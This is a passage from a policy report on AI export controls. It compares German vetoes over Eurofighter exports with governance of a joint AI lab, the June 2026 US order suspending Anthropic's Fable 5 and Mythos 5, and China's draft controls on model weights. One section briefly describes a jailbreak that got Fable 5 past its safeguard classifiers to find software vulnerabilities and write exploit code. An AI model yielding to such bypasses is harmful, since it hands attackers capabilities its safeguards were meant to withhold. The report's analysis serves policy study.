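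Germany also had older, commercial reasons to stop opposing the sale. Saudi Arabia was talking to France about the Rafale, which France can sell without another country's approval, and German factories stood to lose work on the Typhoon. Michael Schoellhorn, the head of Airbus's defence business, had urged Berlin to align its export policy with its partners' (Aviation Week's *German Government No Longer Opposing British Sale Of Eurofighters To Saudi Arabia*). In Shephard's *Sky high diplomacy*, the analyst Housniya Jbeily said she believed that Britain and Italy had been pressing Germany, and warned that Riyadh could turn to China or even Russia if Germany kept blocking the sale.

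The timing suggests that the stated reason triggered the decision. Pressure from industry and from Britain had not changed the government's position in July 2023, and the main change six months later was the war in Gaza. But the German press had already reported in 2023 that Scholz and his finance minister, Christian Lindner, were inclined to give way to Britain. Baerbock's announcement may therefore have publicly justified something that part of the government already wanted.

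Saudi Arabia had still not ordered the aircraft in February 2026, when FlightGlobal's *BAE officials upbeat over follow-on Typhoon prospect with Saudi Arabia* described a Saudi need for 54 fighters, with the Rafale and Boeing's F-15EX as rivals. BAE was offering final assembly in Saudi Arabia to win the order. Germany's refusal cannot fully explain the delay, since Saudi Arabia had been free to sign for two years, but the refusal gave competitors more than five years in which Britain could not promise delivery.

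### Turkey's 20 aircraft

Turkey's interest in the Typhoon became public in 2022, while its talks with the United States about F-16 fighters dragged on, according to Report's *Türkiye signs key deal for acquiring Eurofighter jets* (2026). In March 2023, Berlin received a preliminary enquiry about 40 aircraft that Britain would build with German parts, *Der Spiegel* reported (Dnevni avaz's *Njemačka odobrila prodaju borbenih aviona Eurofighter Turskoj*).

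Germany's Security Council blocked the sale because of tensions between Turkey and Greece (Bloomberg Government's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025)). Greece is not a partner in the Typhoon, but it belongs to NATO and the EU, as Germany does. A partner's veto can thus protect a country that has no say in the project. A member of a joint lab might similarly refuse a customer because it is in a dispute with one of the member's allies.

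On 23 July 2025 Friedrich Merz's new government approved the export, and Britain and Turkey signed a memorandum of understanding in Istanbul the same day. The government spokesman, Stefan Kornelius, said Berlin had answered industry's enquiry positively and Turkey could now decide whether to order. Turkish press reports dated the end of the German veto to 2024, perhaps because Berlin had signalled a softer line by then, but written approval came only in 2025.

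Turkey ordered 20 aircraft in October 2025 for £5.4 billion, or £270 million each, including weapons and integration work. The whole deal could reach £8 billion. Yaylali (2026) therefore calculates in *Turkey, UK sign training and support deal for multibillion-dollar Eurofighter order* that the training and support contract signed on 25 March 2026 could be worth up to £2.6 billion. By November BAE had begun assembling the first front fuselage (Singsit, 2026, *BAE starts front-fuselage assembly for Türkiye's first Typhoon*). Delivery should begin in 2030.

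British ministers said the sale would strengthen NATO's eastern flank and support 20,000 British jobs, almost 6,000 of them at the two BAE sites that build and assemble the aircraft. It was the first export order for the Typhoon since 2017. Germany had similar interests but said less about them. When it ordered 20 more Typhoons for its own air force in June 2024, Scholz presented the order partly as help for the defence industry (Sprenger, 2024, *Germany leans into Eurofighter with new order of 20 jets*). Turkey's order gives German suppliers more work at no cost to the German budget.

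Exports also spread the fixed costs of a production line over more aircraft. If a line costs £1 billion to keep open however many aircraft it makes, that cost is £50 million per aircraft when it makes 20 and £25 million when it makes 40. Partners that block each other's sales therefore make their own aircraft more expensive.

Turkey also plans to acquire 12 used Typhoons from Oman and 12 from Qatar (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye signs key deal with UK on Eurofighter partnership*). Its deal with Britain allows such transfers, but each needs a separate sales contract (The Jerusalem Post, *Turkey to buy Eurofighter Typhoon jets from Qatar, waiting for sale contract*). Together with the new aircraft, these would give Turkey 44 Typhoons, four more than Germany approved, so it is unclear whether Berlin would have to consent again. A joint lab that licensed model weights to an outsider would need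 to decide in advance who must agree before the outsider can pass them on.

### A treaty that limits objections

France and Germany tried to reduce such disputes with an agreement on arms exports of 21 October 2019 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, *Das Deutsch-Französische Abkommen vom 21. Oktober 2019 über Ausfuhrkontrollen im Rüstungsbereich*, 2019). The Brussels research institute GRIP (2021) concluded that the agreement had not produced a common approach to exports outside Europe. In September 2021 the two governments signed a separate, similar treaty with Spain. That treaty took effect in June 2022, and Britain joined it on 5 December 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Agreement on Defence Export Controls*). Italy, the fourth Typhoon partner, is not a party.

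The UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, the English text of the treaty, sets different rules for different products:

- For a joint government programme, the selling state must tell its partners well before formal negotiations begin. A partner may oppose the sale only in exceptional cases, when it would compromise that partner's "direct interests or its national security". It must object within two months and try to propose alternatives.
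- For a project between companies that the governments have recognised as a joint one, the same grounds and the same deadline apply.
- For other components, a supplying state must license its parts without delay if they make up less than 20 percent of the exported system's value. It can still refuse on the same two grounds.

The 20 percent rule would not have helped Britain to sell the Typhoon. The rule does not apply to joint government programmes, according to the UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026). The treaty also excludes aircraft engines and complete airframes for combat aircraft from the rule. The provisions on joint government programmes can cover existing programmes, but the guidance does not name the Typhoon and leaves it to Britain's defence ministry to identify which programmes qualify.

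Germany had lifted both of its vetoes before Britain joined the treaty, so they did not test it. The treaty's limits on objections would probably have made it hard for Germany to defend blocking the Saudi sale, because the killing of a journalist and a war in Yemen did not directly threaten German security. Blocking the Turkish sale would have been easier to justify, since a conflict between two NATO members would affect Germany as their ally. But Germany would have had two months to object, and it took 28 months to answer.

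The treaty has no court or arbitrator to decide whether an objection is justified. The governments consult each other, and any of them can leave with six months' notice, although it must still honour its commitments on existing requests. Each state also keeps its own licensing system. In its *Government Response to Lords International Agreements Committee 13th Report*, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the result as an expectation that partners will treat joint exports favourably. If Germany refused a licence again, Britain would have to seek a political remedy.

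Supporters of the veto oppose even this much restraint. The GKKE's *Rüstungsexportbericht 2019* (2019), an annual report by a joint body of Germany's Catholic and Protestant churches, demands that Germany keep its power to block joint exports and that no percentage rule weaken it. Without that power, a strict government could end up supplying buyers it would refuse at home, through sales made by a less strict partner.

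Anne-Marie Descôtes, then France's ambassador in Berlin, made the opposite case in *Vom „German-free“ zum gegenseitigen Vertrauen* (2019). She argued that large joint weapons programmes cannot pay for themselves on the European market alone, that companies could not plan around a German policy that depended on domestic politics, and that more and more of them were designing "German-free" products, without German parts. The German government denies that its policy is unpredictable.

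The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. A country can use a veto to uphold its principles only while its partners still need its parts. If Germany blocked so many sales that its partners built the next aircraft without German suppliers, it would have no say over where that aircraft was sold. France had already avoided partner vetoes by building the Rafale, which it could sell alone.

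### One government controls the F-35

A country outside the F-35 programme that wants to buy the American fighter has to persuade the US government. In September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of 48 F-35s and related equipment to Saudi Arabia for $24.3 billion, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of States approves potential $24.3 billion sale* (2026). Eight years earlier, Britain had hoped to sell Saudi Arabia 48 Typhoons.

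American control can also hurt a participant. The United States excluded Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying the Russian S-400 air defence system. Turkey repeatedly called this unfair, but the decision was Washington's, and in February 2026 President Trump said that he was "very seriously" considering selling Turkey the aircraft. Turkey turned to the Typhoon partly because one government had shut it out of the F-35.

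An outside buyer of the Eurofighter needs four licences, any of which can be refused, but at least one partner has a commercial reason to argue for the sale, as Britain did in Berlin. A buyer of the F-35 needs only one licence, which is simpler to obtain from a friendly government, but after a quarrel no other government has equal power to argue for the buyer. A joint lab modelled on the F-35, as Belfield proposes, would put its outside customers in the same position. Washington showed with its June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models that it is willing to control access to AI.

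### What would count as a part of a model?

Germany can block Typhoon sales because every new aircraft needs new German parts. The lab can copy a finished model's weights without anything more from the members, so a member that contributed to the training cannot stop a later sale by withholding its help.

| Contribution | Does the finished model still need it? | How the member could block access |
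|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, to answer requests, though other chips may do | Refuse new chips, or sell them on condition that they do not serve certain customers |
| Training data | No, the lab already has what it learnt | Only through terms agreed when it supplied the data |
| Staff | No, except to maintain and improve the model | Recall its experts, which would mostly hurt the next model |
| The data centre that holds the weights | Yes, unless another site has a copy | Refuse an export licence, or shut the service down |

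When the lab sells hosted access, chips are the closest equivalent to aircraft parts. Every answer takes computing time, much as every flying hour uses up spare parts, and a lab with more customers needs more chips. A member that makes chips could demand a say over who uses the service, just as Germany must consent before Britain passes ammunition to Qatar. Its threat to withhold chips would be weaker if the lab already had enough or could buy them elsewhere, and it would not stop the lab from licensing the model's weights to a customer with its own computers.

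Contributing data gives a member at most a legal hold over the model's export. Suppose a member lets the lab train on its hospital records on condition that the weights never leave the member states. If the lab then licensed the weights to an outsider, the member could not remove its records from the model. Excluding them would probably require training a new one. The member could sue, but only if the agreement had named a court. The members would be safer agreeing on the model's export terms before anyone hands over data.

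Under a 20 percent rule, the members would also have to decide how to measure each member's part. Suppose the imagined lab spends €1 billion on a model. E's data centre supplies €600 million of computing, A and B each supply staff worth €150 million, and C supplies data worth €100 million. If the members count what each supplied, only E reaches 20 percent and keeps a say. If they count what each paid, which is proportional to its votes, A and B reach the threshold with 40 and 25 percent, and E falls short with 8. Neither measure reflects how much the model depends on each contribution. For example, C's data might be the reason the model is good at medicine, even if it cost little.

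The European treaty applies only to goods on the EU's Common Military List, so it would not cover a general-purpose civilian model. The lab's founders would need their own list of contributions that give a member a right to object.

The number of complete copies of the weights would matter more than any percentage. If E has the only copy, it can block every weight licence. If all five members have a copy, any of them could license an outsider, so E could not stop a buyer from going to A. The Typhoon partners avoid both problems because none of them has a complete set of parts. MacAskill's proposal to split the key to the weights among the founders would do the same for a model, with the advantage that the members could choose how many of them must agree.

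Members that keep full copies could instead promise not to license anyone without consulting the others. The European treaty is a useful model for the terms, which include early notice, limited grounds for objecting and a two-month deadline, but a joint lab would also need a rule for when a member doesn't respond. Silence could count as consent for hosted access, which the lab can end later, but it should count as a refusal for a weight licence.

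## The American order of June 2026 on access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Germany's refusals delayed new Typhoons, but Saudi Arabia could keep flying the ones it had. In June 2026 the US government stopped a service that customers were already using. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, and the company switched both off for all customers the same day. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Lawyers doubt that American export law covers hosted access, but the models still went offline. A joint lab with American computers, staff or contractors could have to cut off its customers just as quickly.

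### From a voluntary review to a licence

On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. Participating developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. This part of the order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

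On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to defend against cyberattacks. The dates come from Anthropic's own timeline, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), because press and legal accounts are less reliable on such details. For example, a law firm's article on Mondaq dates Mythos 5 to April, probably through confusion with its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview.

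Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. It made Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) collects press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the government and that the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed the method. According to another report, officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim has a single anonymous source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. Hoefer, writing three days after the order, describes a jailbreak of Mythos, but Anthropic's later timeline shows that the Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The difference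 matters because the public could use Fable 5, whereas Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required an individual licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. Lutnick gave no reasons and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The requirement applied to Anthropic's foreign employees and, as worded, to the British government testers who had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

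Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and according to the law firm, it had 90 minutes to comply. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic and the American government still disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When it later ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result. It adds that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

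The administration gives a different account of the hours before the letter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties had already asked Lutnick whether his department first requested a voluntary pause, how long it gave the company to respond, and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

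### How access returned

In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

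| Date | Legal position | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No licence needed | The public worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign national | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Exemption for Mythos 5 and named organisations | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic restored their access |
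| 30 June | No licence needed | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | No licence needed | The public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

Some reports contradict this sequence. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Fable 5 returned in June with nationality checks, which Anthropic's timeline rules out. National Law Review describes Mythos as still limited to approved American institutions after 1 July. This was probably true in practice, but the licence requirement had ended. Anthropic was still working out with the government which American and foreign partners to add, so the government still influenced the customer list.

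Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new classifier that, in more than 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised designated officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers and a significant amount of computing power for government research. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. This did not formally contradict the executive order, which had disclaimed any authority for mandatory approval only four weeks earlier, because the disclaimer concerned the new voluntary scheme and Lutnick relied on export law.

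In a joint lab, such a settlement would cause trouble among the members. If the host demanded the same concessions before restoring a service, it would gain early access and computing power that the other members had not voted to give it, and customers in every country would get a stricter model because of a negotiation with one government.

The government was also able to limit access to a model without requiring a licence. It asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed, DW reported.

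### What the letter claimed in law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, bypassing the government's published list of controlled items. BIS had used such a letter in April 2025 to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its own financial filing was the only public record of the letter.

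According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, the June letter cited two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

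The department has both powers, but it had to take several disputed steps to apply them to a chatbot's foreign customers. The first was to treat the model as controlled "technology", which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter does not identify any such item. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

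The order also had to treat a customer's use of the model as an export. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule excluded merely potential access from the meaning of "release". A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code, so the essay considers it a considerable stretch to call this a release.

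The government's best reply is that enough of a model's answers could amount to a transfer of the technology, because someone could train an imitation on them. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this, a practice called distillation. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can reconstruct a program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rules exclude that version. The comparison weakens the government's argument but does not refute it, because distillation may recover more of a model's ability than reverse engineering usually recovers of a program.

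Finally, the ban was broader than the reason given for it. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including a Canadian programmer at an American firm. Excluding all foreigners might be defensible if the company had no other way to keep out Chinese intelligence officers, but Lutnick did not make that argument in the letter.

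The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress believes BIS lacks this power now. The bill supports that reading but does not prove it, because legislators also write bills to confirm powers that an agency already claims.

The legal doubts are much smaller when foreigners handle the weights. The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. The government's case was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers and weakest for its millions of foreign customers.

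### A customer goes to court

Anthropic did not challenge the letter. The lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and asked the court to set the directive aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5.

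Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which removed the immediate harm, and no outlet appears to have reported a ruling. The American government was able to stop the service for 18 days with weak legal arguments. A host government that wants only a short interruption, or wants to force concessions, may not need arguments that would survive in court.

Legion's contract also shows that a customer's rights offer little protection when the supplier must obey its government. An outsider buying hosted access from a joint lab could negotiate a fixed price, a long term and a notice period, as earlier cases suggest it should. But these terms would not bind the host government, which is not a party to the contract. The outsider could also ask for compensation for interruptions, but the lab would probably refuse to insure customers against the actions of its own members.

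### The older rule on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had already addressed the copying of model weights. It added the weights of advanced closed models to the control list as entry 4E091. Exporting them anywhere required a licence, and BIS would presume against granting one outside a short list of allies. The rule did not cover published weights.

The rule also extended American export law to the weights of models trained abroad in facilities built around advanced American chips.

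The rule remains in the regulations, although the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it and the Harvard essay describes it as rescinded. *National Law Review* shows that the announcement was only a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule. The department never published an amendment, and its regulatory plan says that a replacement "will formally rescind" the old rule. The plan set a deadline of 30 September 2026 and provided for the replacement to take effect without prior public comment. Until a published rule removes the old text, the department could start enforcing it again without notice.

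For a joint lab, this matters at least as much as the June letter. Even if its facilities were spread among mid-sized countries, as Abecassis and colleagues propose for their partnership, the members would need an American licence to send a closed model's weights to an outsider if the facilities ran on Nvidia's chips and the United States revived the 2025 rule. They might also need one to send the weights from one member state to another. The rule would not cover openly released models, so a lab that wanted independence from American export law would have a reason to publish models that its own safety specialists would prefer to keep closed.

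### Allies, rivals and the government's defence

The order took effect just before the G7 summit in Evian. Over lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron warned that an American power to cut off access "from one day to the next" would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. In the Netherlands, IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* expected little immediate economic damage, since the models were only days old, but called the order an unprecedented warning. Axios reported that allies had lost tools they were using for cyber defence. The damage would grow with dependence, since a hospital that had run on Fable 5 for three years, for example, could not have quickly gone back to an older model.

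Some commentators expected Chinese companies to gain from the order. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which *National Law Review* calls the first Chinese model to overtake Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. According to the same article, Chinese models process about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Neither fact shows that the June order helped Chinese companies, because Moonshot must have begun work on Kimi K3 well before the order, and the article says Chinese models had been on the rise for eighteen months. The order did give customers a reason to prefer a model they can download, although Beijing was soon considering export controls of its own.

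*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary by Michael Aaron Cody, argues that the order failed because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered similar capabilities and stayed on sale. He compares it to the American attempt in the 1990s to control strong encryption, which the government largely gave up because it could not contain published mathematics. His first argument is good if the aim was to deny attackers a capability. The comparison with encryption fits downloadable weights much better than hosted access, because nobody could copy Fable 5 and the order cut off every customer within hours.

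Michael, by contrast, cites the same old limits on encryption as a precedent for controlling AI companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the government's fuller defence at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications receive. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order.

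That remark makes the voluntary scheme look less voluntary. In October, after the White House had made him a vice chair of its new Super Intelligence Force, Michael confirmed the position, agreeing when asked that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The June letter should therefore count as a policy the government may use again, even though it lasted less than three weeks.

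Hoefer notes that the government has not openly chosen between two standards for restricting models. Under the first, which Anthropic argued for, it would restrict a model only if the model adds to what attackers can already do with others. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The second standard is easier to administer and would cover nearly every frontier model, including a joint lab's. But irreversibility is mainly a concern for weights, so it gives less reason to ban hosted access in advance.

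### One member's letter

The imagined lab's host, E, could already block a weight licence that the other four members had approved. The June order shows that a host can also block hosted access, even after the service has begun. Even if E had voted for the service, its commerce minister could stop it a year later with a letter to the director.

An American order against "foreign nationals", like Lutnick's, would apply to the officials of every other member state as well as to foreign customers and the lab's own non-American staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their users, and Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow such checks. They would let a lab obey an order against one country without cutting off the others, but under an order like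 Lutnick's only American customers would keep access.

Moving the data centre would not end all American control over the lab, because the company that runs the model and the chips it runs on may also be American.

| American link | How Washington could stop access | What would limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in the United States | Require a licence for foreign users | A treaty promise to license what the members approve; a second site abroad |
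| Foreign staff there | Treat their access to weights as a deemed export | A standing permission for all the lab's staff |
| American contractor | Send the letter to the contractor, with penalties | Lab ownership of the weights, and other staff able to run the model |
| American chips abroad | Revive the 2025 rule, or attach conditions to chip sales | An exemption for the lab's models |

A January 2026 rule already allows sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China case by case, on terms that include a promise from cloud companies not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips.

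A contractor may also get into a dispute with its government over something unrelated to the lab. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A court blocked parts of the government's action in March. MacAskill's AGI project would hire a company to develop its model, so its members would want to be sure they could replace the company without losing the model.

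### What a treaty would need

The governments behind Urenco's American plant promised to permit the transfer of centrifuge technology only as far as their laws allowed. The same promise would not have stopped the June order, because Lutnick claimed to be applying existing law. The host of a joint lab would have to promise that a vote of the members counts as its export licence. The promise would also have to cover hosted access, staff and re-exports (transfers from one foreign country to another) explicitly, to prevent later disputes over what "export" means. Lutnick's letter of 26 June could serve as a model, since it exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement. A treaty could do the same for every customer the members approve, but without a right like his to change the list at will.

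In the United States, Congress would probably have to write this promise into law, because the commerce secretary acts under a statute. A later Congress could repeal that law, but only by a public vote, whereas Commerce Secretary Lutnick needed only a letter to issue the June order.

No government is likely to give up the power to act in an emergency. If the NSA learnt on a Friday afternoon that criminals were using the lab's model against American hospitals, it would not wait for a meeting of the member states. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is transparent and rests on technical facts. The treaty could let the host suspend hosted access at once for, say, fourteen days, on conditions that the June order did not meet:

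- The host gives its evidence to every member, and not only to the lab's director.
- It suspends only the customers or functions that create the danger, where the lab can separate them.
- The suspension ends after fourteen days unless the members vote to prolong it.

The rule for what happens after the deadline is as important as the deadline. Suppose A and E, with 48 percent of the votes, want to keep the service off, while B, C and D, with 52 percent, want it back, and either side needs two-thirds. If a suspension lapses unless the members vote to prolong it, the service returns on the fifteenth day. If it continues until the members vote to lift it, the service could stay off for years against the wishes of the majority.

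The host needs to object earlier when a lab licenses the weights, because a suspension achieves nothing once a foreign ministry has them. The treaty should require the host to object before the lab sends the weights, within a fixed period like the two months in the European agreement on arms exports.

The members could also protect themselves by keeping a second copy of the weights, with enough computing power to serve customers, in another member state. This would work even if the host broke the treaty. But it would give thieves a second target and cost a great deal, since the second site would need chips and staff that the lab might use only in a dispute. MacAskill's plan to put half of the AGI project's computing power outside the United States would recover its costs more easily, because both sites would operate every day. But each site would need the complete weights to answer requests,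 so either host government could physically seize them, and the members would have to trust two hosts instead of one.

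## China's draft export controls on AI models

Four months after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, China proposed to control exports of AI models through a published list. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft under which the weights of the most advanced Chinese models could not leave the country without a licence. Foreigners could still use those models through hosted access, and licences for open release would be almost automatic. The draft would mainly restrict transfers of weights to foreign governments or firms that want their own copy.

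### A proposal and a duty already in force

The ministries want to add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The list is a draft, and the public had until 15 November to comment on it, although the headline of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) suggests that the restrictions already apply.

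A separate duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue enters into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the export with the commerce ministry. The Hong Kong news agency report 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) gives the cases that require registration:

- selling or otherwise transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
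- licensing technology held in China for use abroad;
- a foreign entity taking over as owner or actual controller of the technology;
- any other case that the ministry specifies by notice.

Exporters must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. The duty also covers exports already under way on 16 October. Registration tells the ministry what is leaving the country. It is not a licence, as the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no interim registration scheme in any earlier revision of the catalogue and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it settles the final rules.

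The rule on changes of control probably responds to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the draft rules, similar deals would need an export licence. ChinaTalk concludes that moving a company's headquarters abroad would not take it out of Beijing's reach.

### The three tests for a model's weights

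The draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights;
- its capability has reached a "global leading level", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms.

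Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), the source code, the architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", but ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data rule as a separate entry on the list.

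No released Chinese model had met the computing test by 20 October. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit. A developer that tripled its training compute every year would reach the limit in about eighteen months.

Four Chinese models meet the size test: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The size test can cover models that fall under the computing limit, because many Chinese developers use mixture of experts, a design that reduces training compute by activating only part of the network for each piece of text. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part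 of a word) in the training text. On an assumed 40 trillion tokens, such a model would need about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the limit. With all its parameters active, it would need 5.8 × 10²⁶, almost six times the limit.

It is harder to tell which models the ranking test would cover, partly because the note doesn't name the organisations whose rankings count. The note includes rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency and other measures. Five measures with one ranking each could cover as many as 50 models. Kimi K3 would probably qualify through its position on coding leaderboards. A small, cheap model could qualify through popularity alone, and ChinaTalk notes that the usage measure could bring in weaker models.

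The draft would also restrict models based on their training data. It would prohibit exports of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and offered as a service. Models trained on "important data", a broader category, would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception where important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, provided that the important data does not substantially improve core research capabilities in its field, the developer takes the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data. If the share is counted in tokens, the model in the example above could use 40 billion tokens of important data, roughly the length of 300,000 books. Lawfully obtained, publicly available data is also exempt. Neither exception exempts a model that meets one of the three tests.

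The two data entries would give the Chinese state legal control over a joint lab's model trained on the data they cover, even if the data never left China. For example, a lab that trained its model in China on Chinese hospital records might be unable to move the model out of the country.

### What a licence involves

China prohibits the export of some technologies, restricts others by requiring a licence, and requires exporters of the rest only to register their contracts. The draft would prohibit the export of six AI technologies and restrict 17 others, including the core technology of large models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies is based on China's foreign trade law and technology trade regulations and is separate from the controls on dual-use goods.

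The catalogue lists technologies and leaves the review procedure to other laws, according to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). In practice, exporters apply through provincial commerce offices. Under the technology trade regulations, the commerce ministry reviews an application with the science ministry and has 30 working days to decide. If it approves, it issues a letter of intent, and the exporter may negotiate the substance of the deal and sign a contract only after that. The ministry then has 15 working days to decide on the licence. The two stages add up to nine working weeks, plus time for negotiation and any secrecy review.

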